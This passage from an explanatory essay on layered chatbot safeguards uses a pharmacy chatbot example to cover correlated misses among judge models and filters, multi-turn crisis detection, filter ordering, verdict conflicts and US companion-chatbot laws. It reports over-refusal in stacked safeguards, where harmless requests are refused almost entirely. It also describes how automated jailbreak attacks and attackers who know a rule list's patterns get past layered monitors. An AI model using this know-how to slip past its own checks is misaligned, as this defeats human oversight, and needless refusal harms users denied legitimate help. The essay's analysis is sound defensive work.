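If all three are true, the joint miss rate (the share of unsafe cases that every module misses) is the product of the separate miss rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much depends on the second premise. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, the joint rate would stay at 10%, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

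The first premise is rarely in doubt. The third is true when modules run in parallel, but not in a cascade, where the second check never receives what the first lets through. Developers tend to assume the second premise without testing it, although some word it carefully. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, for example, proposes catching misaligned models with "many largely-independent lines of defense".

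The customer's eighth message to the pharmacy shows how the second premise can fail. The input screen and the output check both missed the danger because neither had her first seven messages. A third check that read only the latest turn would probably have missed it too.

### The formula for two modules

Suppose two modules examine the same unsafe cases, and each case gets a 1 if a module misses it and a 0 if the module catches it. If the modules miss shares p1 and p2 of the cases, the share that both miss is exactly

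p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the product from the multiplication argument. In the second term, ρ is the correlation between the two modules' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the modules tend to miss the same cases, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

If 5 of the pharmacy's 10,000 daily messages are unsafe, it receives 1,825 unsafe messages a year. With two modules that each miss 10%, the correlation makes this much difference:

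| Correlation (ρ) | Joint miss rate | Messages both modules miss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 51 |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 89 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 183 |

A correlation of 0.2 sounds weak, but it nearly triples the number of missed messages.

Low correlations are even more misleading when one module is much better than the other. If a guard model misses 5% of unsafe messages and a word list misses 30%, the correlation between their misses can't exceed 0.35. At 0.35, the word list misses everything the guard model misses, so it adds no protection. Developers should therefore look at the joint miss rate as well as the correlation.

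### Judges that miss the same cases

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses on 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to carry out, such as destroying data or exposing passwords. Two judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus, each missed 59 of them, or 10.5%. Multiplication predicts that both would miss about 6 actions (1.1%). In fact both missed 29 (5.2%). Putting these figures into the formula gives

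ρ = (0.0518 − 0.0111) ÷ 0.0943 ≈ 0.43.

Opus caught nearly 90% of all the forbidden actions but only about half of those that Haiku had missed. To express what such a pair is worth, Yang calculates how many independent layers, each as good as these judges, would have the same joint miss rate:

ln 0.0518 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3.

An operator who pays for two judges therefore gets the protection of about 1.3 independent ones.

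Pairing Opus with a rule list of 174 text patterns worked much better. The list alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge, but the list and Opus both missed only 7 actions, compared with the 8 expected if they failed independently.

The table shows how many of the 560 actions got past every member of several combinations. It has two counts because a judge could also send an action to a human for review.

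| Combination | Missed, if human review counts as a catch | Missed, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | 32 |
| Those three and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| Rule list and Haiku | 9 | 14 |
| Rule list and Opus | 7 | 7 |
| Rule list and all four judges | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 caught 21 of the 26 actions that the three Claude judges missed, but it blocked only 13 of them and sent the other 8 to a human. The first column counts both as catches, which makes GPT-5.5 look like an excellent fourth judge. Nobody at the pharmacy opens the inbox before nine in the morning, so the second column, which counts only blocked actions, would be the right one for most of the night. By that count, the rule list with any single judge missed fewer actions (7 to 14) than all four judges together (19).

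Buying judges from different companies helped little. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a labelling task with 1,000 items. All nine judge models were wrong on 51 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes:

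9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

By the same formula, even a hundred judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

These results are a good reason not to assume that adding a second judge solves the problem, but a weaker reason to trust word lists in a chatbot, because Yang's cases were tool actions, not dialogue. A command that deletes a database has to contain certain words, but someone in despair can say so in any words or only hint at it. In Reddy and Reddy's experiment, a word list let through 24 of 50 requests for dieting advice (48%). If a list with that miss rate is paired with a judge that misses 10%, the pair still misses about 5% even when their misses are independent.

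Yang found the same weakness when the actions changed. The rule list missed 46 of 87 forbidden actions from cloud computing and related areas, which it did not target. On a collection from another team, where every layer missed most cases, combinations of the rule list and a judge got only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Even on the original 560 actions, Yang's tests could not rule out a correlation between the rule list and the judges, though they detected none. The list had also been tuned on 129 of those actions.

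Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rule list's patterns can avoid them all, and the joint miss rate then equals the judge's miss rate.

### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Two modules with nothing in common can still miss the same messages, because some messages are hard for both. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unsafe messages are easy and 100 are hard. Each module misses 4% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and for any given message their misses are independent. Each module then misses 36 easy messages and 70 hard ones, an overall miss rate of 10.6%. Both modules miss 1 or 2 of the same easy messages and 49 of the same hard ones, a joint miss rate of about 5%. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 1.1%.

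These invented figures are very close to Yang's real ones for Haiku and Opus. As Yang notes, Eckhardt and Lee made the general point in 1985 that separately written versions of the same program can fail together just because some inputs are hard for all of them.

Which fix would help the pharmacy depends on which explanation is right. If two judges share a blind spot because they learned from similar data, a judge built differently may catch what they miss. If the messages are hard to judge because they contain too little evidence, another judge won't help, but the earlier part of the conversation might. Yang could not settle how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted human review.

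In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and then Llama-2-7B, two open chatbots from 2023 that are tiny and weakly protected by current standards. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two filters for unusual text, a cautionary system prompt, and a program that sent the chatbot several slightly garbled copies of each message and followed the majority of its replies. An automated attacker tried to get the chatbots to answer 100 harmful requests.

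Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean three different things, which need different experiments.

| Quantity | What the experiment compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Each safeguard faces its own version of a harmful request, adapted to get past it | Can an attacker get the same content past both? |
| Shared misses | Both safeguards receive identical messages | Do they miss the same messages? |
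| Remaining risk | The attacker faces the complete system | How often does an attack succeed? |

The formula for two modules should include only shared misses, which are attacks that both modules miss. Testing each safeguard with attacks adapted to it and then calculating a correlation measures shared vulnerability, which may be much higher or lower than the level of shared misses.

To test for shared vulnerability, they measured how much correlation to expect from the requests alone by running the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards. The attack's successes in one run correlated with those in another at 0.62 on average. A pair of safeguards would have to exceed this "null" correlation to show a shared vulnerability. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65, and the highest was 0.026 above the null, well within its margin of error. The experiment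 therefore detected no more overlap in these pairs than the requests alone would produce.

Case difficulty accounted for most of the overlap. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how easily the unprotected chatbot answered each request, the average correlation among these pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The drop was only 34% on Llama-2, which refuses much more readily, so the share that difficulty explains depends on the response model. The misses are still not independent, but their overlap is poor evidence that two safeguards work in similar ways.

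### Testing the assembled system

When two safeguards miss exactly the same messages, the reason can be that neither blocked anything, rather than that they share a blind spot. On 800 identical messages, the misses of one of the text filters and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither had blocked a single message, so both passed on whatever Vicuna replied. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the same messages through the unprotected chatbot, because a safeguard whose results match the chatbot's own is doing nothing.

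To measure the remaining risk, they attacked the complete system. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let 57.3% of attacks succeed. The predicted rate was 47.3%, based on the share of requests for which attacks had beaten each of the six separately. The best of the six let through 64.7% when it worked alone, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

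Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would have predicted a combined rate of 14%. That figure is so low partly because every rate includes the chatbot's own resistance, which multiplying then counts six times. Attacks on Vicuna failed 26% of the time even without safeguards. Developers who multiply published attack success rates make the same mistake.

Only the guard model greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, to 3.0% by itself. Adding the other six safeguards lowered it to 2.3%, or two fewer successful attacks in 300. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a different automated attacker, with about a thirtieth as many tries, the guard model let 19% through. A joint miss rate therefore holds only for attacks like those in the test.

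Which of the three quantities a developer needs depends on the user. A customer in distress isn't trying to get past the safety modules, so the pharmacy can estimate its risk from the misses the modules share on realistic conversations. A customer who wants help forging a prescription can reword the request after every refusal, so the pharmacy has to test the assembled system.

### Low failure rates from assumed numbers

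Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes a seven-layer system for government chatbots and calculates how often a gradual attack over several turns would get past four of the layers. The attack escapes a filter that analyses meaning 30% of the time, a conversation tracker 15%, an anomaly detector 20% and human reviewers 5%. The product is

0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.045%.

All four rates are estimates. The last also depends on the others, because reviewers mainly look at conversations that earlier layers have flagged, so an attack that escapes the first three layers may never be reviewed. Without the rate for human review, the product is 0.9%, twenty times as high as with it.

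Patil acknowledges that the layers may fail together and recalculates the combined failure rate for assumed correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The published rates are 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%, but the printed formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. Patil also assumes that only 5% of attacks get past the reviewers, so 8.2% is impossible because no more than 5% can get past all four layers.

Patil then simulated four automated layers, including a pattern filter that the calculation had left out, on 716 harmful scenarios. The layers flagged 72.9% of them, but blocked only 29.3%. The other 43.6% would have gone on to further checks, which the simulation did not include. To estimate how many attacks would succeed, Patil gave 30 requests from the 27.1% that the layers missed to a very small language model, which answered 26. This implies an overall failure rate of 23.5%, but only if the further checks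 stopped every request that was flagged but not blocked.

The 0.045% and 23.5% figures are not quite comparable, because most of the simulated scenarios were single requests and the calculation was about gradual attacks. The four layers caught all 40 of the gradual attacks in the simulation, which Patil had written. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 9%, so the result can't distinguish the optimistic calculation from the pessimistic one.

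The results for 20 conversations that mixed several kinds of attack provide a better test. The four layers separately missed 40%, 30%, 20% and 30% of them. If the layers failed independently, the expected joint miss rate would be the product of these rates, 0.7%, but all four missed the same 2 conversations, or 10%. If the true rate were 0.7%, the chance of two or more joint misses would be less than 1%.

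These layers would fail together because three of the four depended on the meaning filter's scores in the simulation. The anomaly detector takes its main measurements from those scores, so an attack that gets a low score from the filter also looks normal to the detector. Patil also programmed the tracker to add less risk whenever the filter found little. These shared inputs matter more than the layers' origins, though Patil argues that layers drawn from fields as different as aviation, immunology and network security will have different weaknesses.

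### False refusals add up

A harmless message gets an answer only if every module lets it through, so each new module can add false alarms. It adds fewer when its mistakes correlate with those of the other modules. Two modules that each stop 5% of harmless messages together stop 9.75% if their mistakes are independent, but only 5% if they always make the same ones. A module that is unlike all the others is therefore the best protection against misses, but also the most likely to stop harmless messages that the others let through.

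Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna, with and without safeguards, on 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8. With one safeguard added at a time, it refused between 8 and 39, and 60 of the requests were refused in at least one of these single-safeguard tests. The assembled system should therefore have refused 60, but it refused 83. It also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests.

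The 23 extra refusals came from modules changing each other's input. The cautionary prompt made Vicuna more hesitant, and the program with the garbled copies then collected several hesitant replies and went with the majority. Neither module would have refused these requests alone, so testing modules one at a time can't find such refusals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that independent refusals would have given 81%, close to the measured 83%. But their calculation counts Vicuna's own 8 refusals seven times, once for each safeguard. If each safeguard's total includes the same 8, counting them once gives about 68%, so the assembled system did considerably worse than independence would predict.

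The guard model alone refused 26 of the 100 harmless requests and let 3.0% of attacks succeed. Using all seven safeguards lowered the attack success rate only slightly, to 2.3%, but raised the number of harmless requests refused to 83.

Patil's design tries to avoid the problem by blocking a message only when a second sign confirms the first flag. In the simulation, this rule reduced false alarms from 13.8% of 720 harmless scenarios to 2.9%. The improvement came entirely from single messages. Among 150 harmless conversations with several turns, the system still blocked 14%, the same share as without the rule. Long conversations give a system more chances to find a second sign, even when nothing is wrong. The conversations with several turns most resemble a chatbot's real traffic, although Patil deliberately put security-related questions in some of them.

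### Separate modules and trained-in safety

If several modules can miss the same problems and still annoy harmless users, it is reasonable to ask whether developers should work on the response model instead. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out both positions for robots controlled by large AI models.

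People who favour training want a model that behaves safely because of what it has learned. Training can shift a model's behaviour broadly towards what its users intend, and if safety is a main goal from the start, it can also shape how the model represents a situation. Another advantage in a chatbot is that the model writing the reply has the whole conversation and doesn't need a flag from another component. For instance, the mental-health chatbot Ash understood a user's private code that its separate classifier missed.

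Kim and colleagues favour separate modules because developers can verify and update each one independently and combine modules that specialise in different dangers, and because the response model can't bypass a check that stands between it and the outside world. They argue that training improves typical behaviour, but that without another safeguard, nothing prevents harm when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation. Real training data also contains few catastrophes to learn from. They are just as critical of relying on one narrow module. A filter that prevents collisions, for example, can't detect when handing somebody a knife is dangerous.

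Their paper argues for a design but reports no experiment, and one part of the design, the last safety filter, transfers poorly to chatbots. In a robot, that filter can enforce a physical limit, such as a minimum distance from a person, but a chatbot has few limits of that kind. The pharmacy can compare every dose in a reply with a database, and the response model can't override the comparison. No database can show whether a customer is in despair, so that check has to rely on another fallible model, and calling it "non-bypassable" means only that it always runs.

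The advantages for testing and auditing transfer better. An outside auditor can run the input screen on labelled messages and inspect its past flags without access to the response model, which may belong to another company. Safety training does not produce a separate component that an auditor could test in this way.

Adding more training of the same kind may also do little to improve safety. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making advanced AI safe against seven conditions in which they might fail. The three cheapest techniques, which train a model on feedback from people, on feedback from AI, or on the judgments of a weaker supervisor, shared five of the seven conditions. One is that a model may behave well in training but differently in new situations. Dung and Mai relied on their own judgment rather than experiments, and their comparison is about catastrophic risks from future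 systems rather than about chatbots. They left out monitoring and testing but consider both promising additions because these methods work so differently from training.

The best evidence that a separate classifier and a trained model can make up for each other's misses comes from the audit of Ash, whose response model offered crisis contacts in nearly every case that the classifier missed. This doesn't show that their misses were independent. The audit did not report how often the response model failed in the roughly 456 conversations that the classifier caught, which is needed to calculate the correlation.

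Alotaibi and Ahmed's second round used Llama-2, which has much stronger safety training than Vicuna. Without safeguards, 14.7% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 74% on Vicuna. Adding the guard model lowered the rate to 1.3%, and with all seven safeguards, none of 300 attacks succeeded. But Llama-2 refused half of the 100 harmless requests even without safeguards, and with all seven it refused every one, along with all 400 in the second set. Training and one good guard model provided nearly all of the protection, while the other six safeguards mainly blocked harmless requests. Newer models refuse far fewer harmless requests, so this problem should be smaller today, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

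Checking replies adds less protection if the same model writes and checks them. A small business might use its response model, with a different prompt, to judge its own replies, but a message that the model misunderstands when it writes a reply is likely to mislead it again when it checks that reply. It is better to combine checks that work differently, such as the probe and classifier that Cunningham and colleagues used together.

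The pharmacy can measure the overlap in its own system with little extra work. When the input screen flags a test message, the software can still have the response model draft a reply, without sending it, and people can grade whether the draft would have been safe. Combined with the graded drafts for messages that the screen missed, these grades give the miss rate of each module and the rate at which both miss. The test set has to be large enough to show whether the failures overlap. With 100 unsafe messages and miss rates of 10%, the pharmacy would expect 1 joint miss if the failures were independent and 5 if they overlapped as much as those of Yang's two judges, a difference that chance could hide. With 560 messages, it would expect about 6 and 27.

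## Deciding which modules come first

Suppose the pharmacy's developers can build only one new module this quarter and want to know which should come first. "First" can mean the module they build first, the module that runs first when a message arrives, or the module whose verdict prevails when two disagree. The same module can rank differently in each of these orders. For example, a word list may catch little that a good guard model misses, so building one is a low priority. If the pharmacy already has a word list, it can run before the guard model because it takes little compute, but its verdict should rarely overrule that of a model that evaluates the whole sentence.

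### Risk priority numbers

To choose what to fix first, many teams that use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) multiply its three scores, with likelihood usually called occurrence:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection.

According to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the scales usually run from 1 to 10, with a written description of each level, so the product lies between 1 and 1,000. The team then works on the problem with the largest number. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) describes this as common practice in Six Sigma, a family of quality-improvement programmes, and argues that the numbers have inherent problems.

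The pharmacy's developers might score four failures like this (the scores are invented):

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input screen refuses a harmless question | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 |
| Chatbot misses a crisis hinted at over several turns | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
| Chatbot repeats a wrong dose from an old leaflet | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
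| Chatbot helps a customer forge a prescription | 6 | 4 | 3 | 72 |

Needless refusals get a 7 for detection because most customers who are refused simply leave. If the developers followed these numbers, they would fix the refusals before a failure that could kill a customer.

The scores are only ranks. A 10 for severity is worse than a 3, but nobody has established that it is 3.3 times as bad. Quality Digest calls the multiplication invalid because ranks have no defined distances between them. Squaring the severity scores keeps them in the same order, but the missed crisis then gets 100 × 2 × 9 = 1,800 and the needless refusal gets 9 × 9 × 7 = 567, which reverses the ranking of the two failures.

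Even if refusals are much more common than missed crises, the missed crisis should still come first if it is bad enough to outweigh the difference. If an occurrence score of 2 stands for one conversation in 100,000 and a 9 for one in 50, refusals are 2,000 times as common, although the scores differ by a factor of only 4.5. Severity scores need the same correction, and few people would dispute that a missed crisis is, on average, more than 2,000 times as bad as a refusal that sends a customer to the telephone.

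Small disagreements between developers can also change the ranking. If one developer gave the missed crisis a 10 for detection, its number would rise to 200, the highest on the list. Bednarczyk and colleagues, who used five-point scales for hospital summaries, found good agreement between reviewers on severity and detectability. That agreement is a reason to collect the separate scores, but it doesn't make the result of multiplying them meaningful.

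### Severity, then added catches

The simplest alternative is to sort by severity and use the other scores only to break ties. The missed crisis then comes first, followed by the wrong dose, the forged prescription and the needless refusal. With ten exact ranks of severity, this rule would put a death that happens once in a billion conversations ahead of a serious injury that happens every week, so a few broad bands work better. According to the podcast Quality during Design, the car industry's latest standard also avoids multiplying the scores, using a table that combines all three into a priority for action.

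Neither method shows which module would help. To find out, the pharmacy needs to count the unsafe cases that each candidate catches and the existing stack misses. Suppose it has 200 unsafe test conversations, and its input screen and output check together miss 40 of them. A second guard model catches 160 of the 200 by itself, but only 8 of those 40. A tracker catches 90 of the 200, but 22 of the 40. The pharmacy should build the tracker, even though it looks worse when tested alone. As Yang's pairs of judges showed, a module's accuracy alone does not predict what it will add.

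Developers have to repeat the count after adding each module, because a module's contribution depends on which others are already in place. In the Tessa experiment by Reddy and Reddy, the word list would add 24 catches if developers built it first, but none if they built it after the judge that checks the draft reply. The experiment can't show whether the word list would add anything on harder prompts, because the judge left nothing for it to catch.

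The count should also separate serious cases from minor ones. A module that catches four missed crises may deserve priority over one that catches 20 requests for help with forged prescriptions. It makes sense to start with the most serious kind of failure and choose the module that catches most of the stack's misses of that kind, as long as the pharmacy can handle its false alarms.

The developers should build a small set of labelled conversations before anything else, because they can't do any of the counting without one. They should do this even though evaluation would come last by this measure, since it catches nothing in live conversations. They can make some repairs straight away without any module, such as deleting the old leaflet.

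### The cheapest running order

Once the pharmacy has several filters, each message can pass through them in turn. If one filter stops a message, the later ones don't need to check it. Unlike the first stage of a cascade, each filter passes on everything it does not stop.

Let filter A cost cA per message and stop a share sA of the messages, and let filter B cost cB and stop a share sB. The average cost per message is

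A first: cA + (1 − sA) × cB

B first: cB + (1 − sB) × cA.

Both sums contain cA + cB. Running A first saves sA × cB, and running B first saves sB × cA. A should therefore go first if sA × cB is larger than sB × cA, which is the same as

cA ÷ sA < cB ÷ sB.

The rule is to sort filters by the compute they use per message divided by the share of messages they stop, lowest first. For example, a word list that uses 1 unit and stops 5% of messages has a ratio of 20, while a judge model that uses 50 units and stops 10% has a ratio of 500. Running the word list first uses an average of 1 + 0.95 × 50 = 48.5 units per message. Running the judge first uses 50 + 0.90 × 1 = 50.9, even though the judge stops twice as many messages.

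The rule extends to any number of independent filters. Swapping two neighbours doesn't change which messages reach the filters before or after them, so swapping any two that are in the wrong order by this ratio lowers the total.

With only two filters, the rule holds even if they tend to stop the same messages, because the formula uses only the share stopped by whichever runs first. With three or more, overlap can change the best order. Suppose the pharmacy adds a small guard model that costs 10 and stops 6% of messages. Its ratio is 167, which would put it between the word list and the judge. But if the word list has already stopped five-sixths of the messages the small model would stop, the model stops only about 1% of those that remain. Its ratio rises to 950, so it should run after the judge or not at all. Developers should therefore measure the share of the remaining messages that each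 filter stops.

At a real pharmacy, the order of the checks would make little difference. If the word list stopped 0.1% of messages and the judge 0.2%, running the word list first would use 50.95 units, and running the judge first would use just under 51. Running both at once would use 51, and the customer would wait only for the slower check. Reddy and Reddy recommend running output checks at the same time and stopping as soon as either fails. The order matters much more for a service under constant attack, where filters stop a large share of the traffic.

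### When safety should override cost

The ordering rule fails when filters lead to different responses, because a message stopped by one filter may still need the response triggered by another. For example, a pharmacy customer might ask for help changing the quantity on her prescription and add that she wants enough tablets to end her life. If the forgery filter is cheaper and runs first, it stops the message before the crisis screen receives it. This saves the pharmacy a fraction of a cent, but the customer receives a notice about prescription fraud.

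The crisis screen should therefore check every message, including those that another filter would block. The tracker should also process every message. If it skips blocked ones, a customer could try ten times to obtain tablets and still have an empty record.

Privacy can also determine the order. If the pharmacy rents its judge model from another company, any filter that masks names and telephone numbers has to run before the message leaves the pharmacy's systems, even if the filter's ratio is poor. The crisis screen may need those details, for instance if a customer names a person she intends to hurt, so it should run on the unmasked text on the pharmacy's own systems.

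### When verdicts conflict

Reddy and Reddy's design shows a draft reply only if every check returns "safe". If any check returns "unsafe" or "uncertain", the system refuses or escalates. A majority vote is more lenient. To compare the two rules, suppose that three modules each catch 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
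|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must flag | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must flag | 27.1% | 0.01% |

With 10,000 messages a day, 5 of them unsafe, the any-flag rule would miss about 2 unsafe messages a year and block about 1,400 harmless ones a day. A majority vote would miss about 51 a year and block about 70 a day. Real modules tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences between the two rules would be smaller.

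Voting makes sense when the voters answer the same question from the same evidence, as three judge models reading one draft would. It's a bad rule for the pharmacy's stack because, after the customer's eighth message, the input screen and output check would outvote the tracker two to one, even though only the tracker has a record of the first seven.

A fixed ranking avoids this by setting in advance which module's verdict prevails. It works well where one module has better information. If a database and a judge model disagree about whether a dose is correct, the database should take priority, provided it is up to date. The tracker should take priority on the risk built up over a session, so the pharmacy needs a separate ranking for each question.

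The hardest conflict arises when a person in crisis also asks for something prohibited. Suppose a customer writes that she wants to die and asks how many of her tablets it would take. The content filter correctly blocks the question. Under the any-flag rule, she would get a standard refusal, which withholds the dose but doesn't help her with the crisis.

Ranking the crisis module above the content filter doesn't solve the problem if the crisis module's verdict replaces the filter's. The chatbot might then respond warmly and also give her the number. A manipulative user could also get around the filter by pretending to be suicidal.

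The system can follow both verdicts by using the content filter's to decide what the reply must leave out and the crisis module's to decide what it must include. The chatbot withholds the number, acknowledges what the customer has said, asks whether she is safe now and puts her in touch with a crisis line. If the draft breaks either requirement, the system should send a prepared crisis message instead of a refusal. The developers also need to make sure the output check doesn't block that message because it mentions suicide.

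Reddy and Reddy's written policy comes close to this, since it requires both a refusal and escalation when a message indicates suicidal intent. But their prototype had no working crisis detection or handoff to a human. The experiment counted only blocked prompts, so a bare refusal to a suicidal user would have counted as a success.

Some conflicts still need a ranking. The crisis module should override a rule that limits the chatbot to pharmacy business, because no single reply can satisfy both. Deciding whether to alert a relative is harder, because the relative may be part of the danger.

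### What the law puts first

Legislators have already decided which module some chatbots must have before launch. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so a refusal alone would not comply. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

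New York's AI companion law came first, taking effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. It prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require crisis protocols, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

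Some of the newer laws require more than a first referral to a crisis line. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires "additional intervention" for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to one. To comply, a system must record the referral, so the law in effect requires a simple tracker. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs. Washington's protocols must cover eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, so a screen that recognised only suicide risk would not be enough there.

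California has since added a second statute, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It keeps the earlier law's crisis protocol for all users but replaces that law's special rules for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, with much more detailed ones. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

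The law's full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), affects several of the modules. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, an operator must assess its risks and document the results, which makes evaluation a condition of release. An upgrade like the one that gave Tessa a generative feature would probably count as a substantial modification. The law also requires operators to switch off memory between conversations by default for children, but it exempts information needed for a child's safety. A tracker could therefore keep its record even with the chatbot's other memory switched off. Separating the two would be difficult in a system like MIRROR, which mixes safety notes with ordinary memories in one text.

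Adam's Law also settles some conflicts between verdicts. If an operator has good grounds to think that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, it has to alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child. The law prohibits chatbots from doing certain things with children, such as encouraging disordered eating, but these prohibitions do not prevent them from offering age-appropriate help with abuse, neglect or bullying. A content filter that blocked every mention of abuse would go further than the law requires and could cut a child off from help.

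New York added its own list in October 2026. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, the new law prohibits a dozen features, including flattery and claims to have emotions, in companion chatbots used by under-18s. The table shows which modules the main duties imply. The last column is an interpretation, because the statutes mostly leave the choice of technology to the operator.

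| Law | Start | Duty | Module it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user | Input screen with a crisis response |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Prevent self-harm content and refer the user | Input screen and output check |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 2027 | Intervene again if suicidal thoughts continue | Tracker |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | Avoid flattery and other listed behaviour with minors | Output check |
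| California, Adam's Law | July 2027 | Assess risks to children before release | Evaluation |

These laws give explicit crises priority over gradual ones. California's duty to refer a user begins when the user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, which the pharmacy's customer never does in her eight messages. An operator could comply by screening single messages well, without tracking the conversation. Its reply could also comply by only listing a hotline, though the psychologists in the Sword Health study might have graded that as too weak.

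Reporting rules may not show how accurately a chatbot detects users in crisis. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. A high number could mean that the chatbot finds people in danger, or that it sends a hotline number whenever someone uses a phrase like "homework is killing me". The number also doesn't measure how many users in danger the chatbot missed.

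The pharmacy probably has no duty under these California laws, because the definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for customer service. Oregon's law has a similar exception, and Tobey and colleagues found business exceptions in every state's law except Hawaii's. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot has less reason to assume it is exempt, because California's definition depends on what a system can do and not on how its maker markets it, as Eichen and Leong point out. The exceptions may also change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. For now, the pharmacy has to decide for itself whether to add the conversation state tracker before improving its answers to questions about opening hours.
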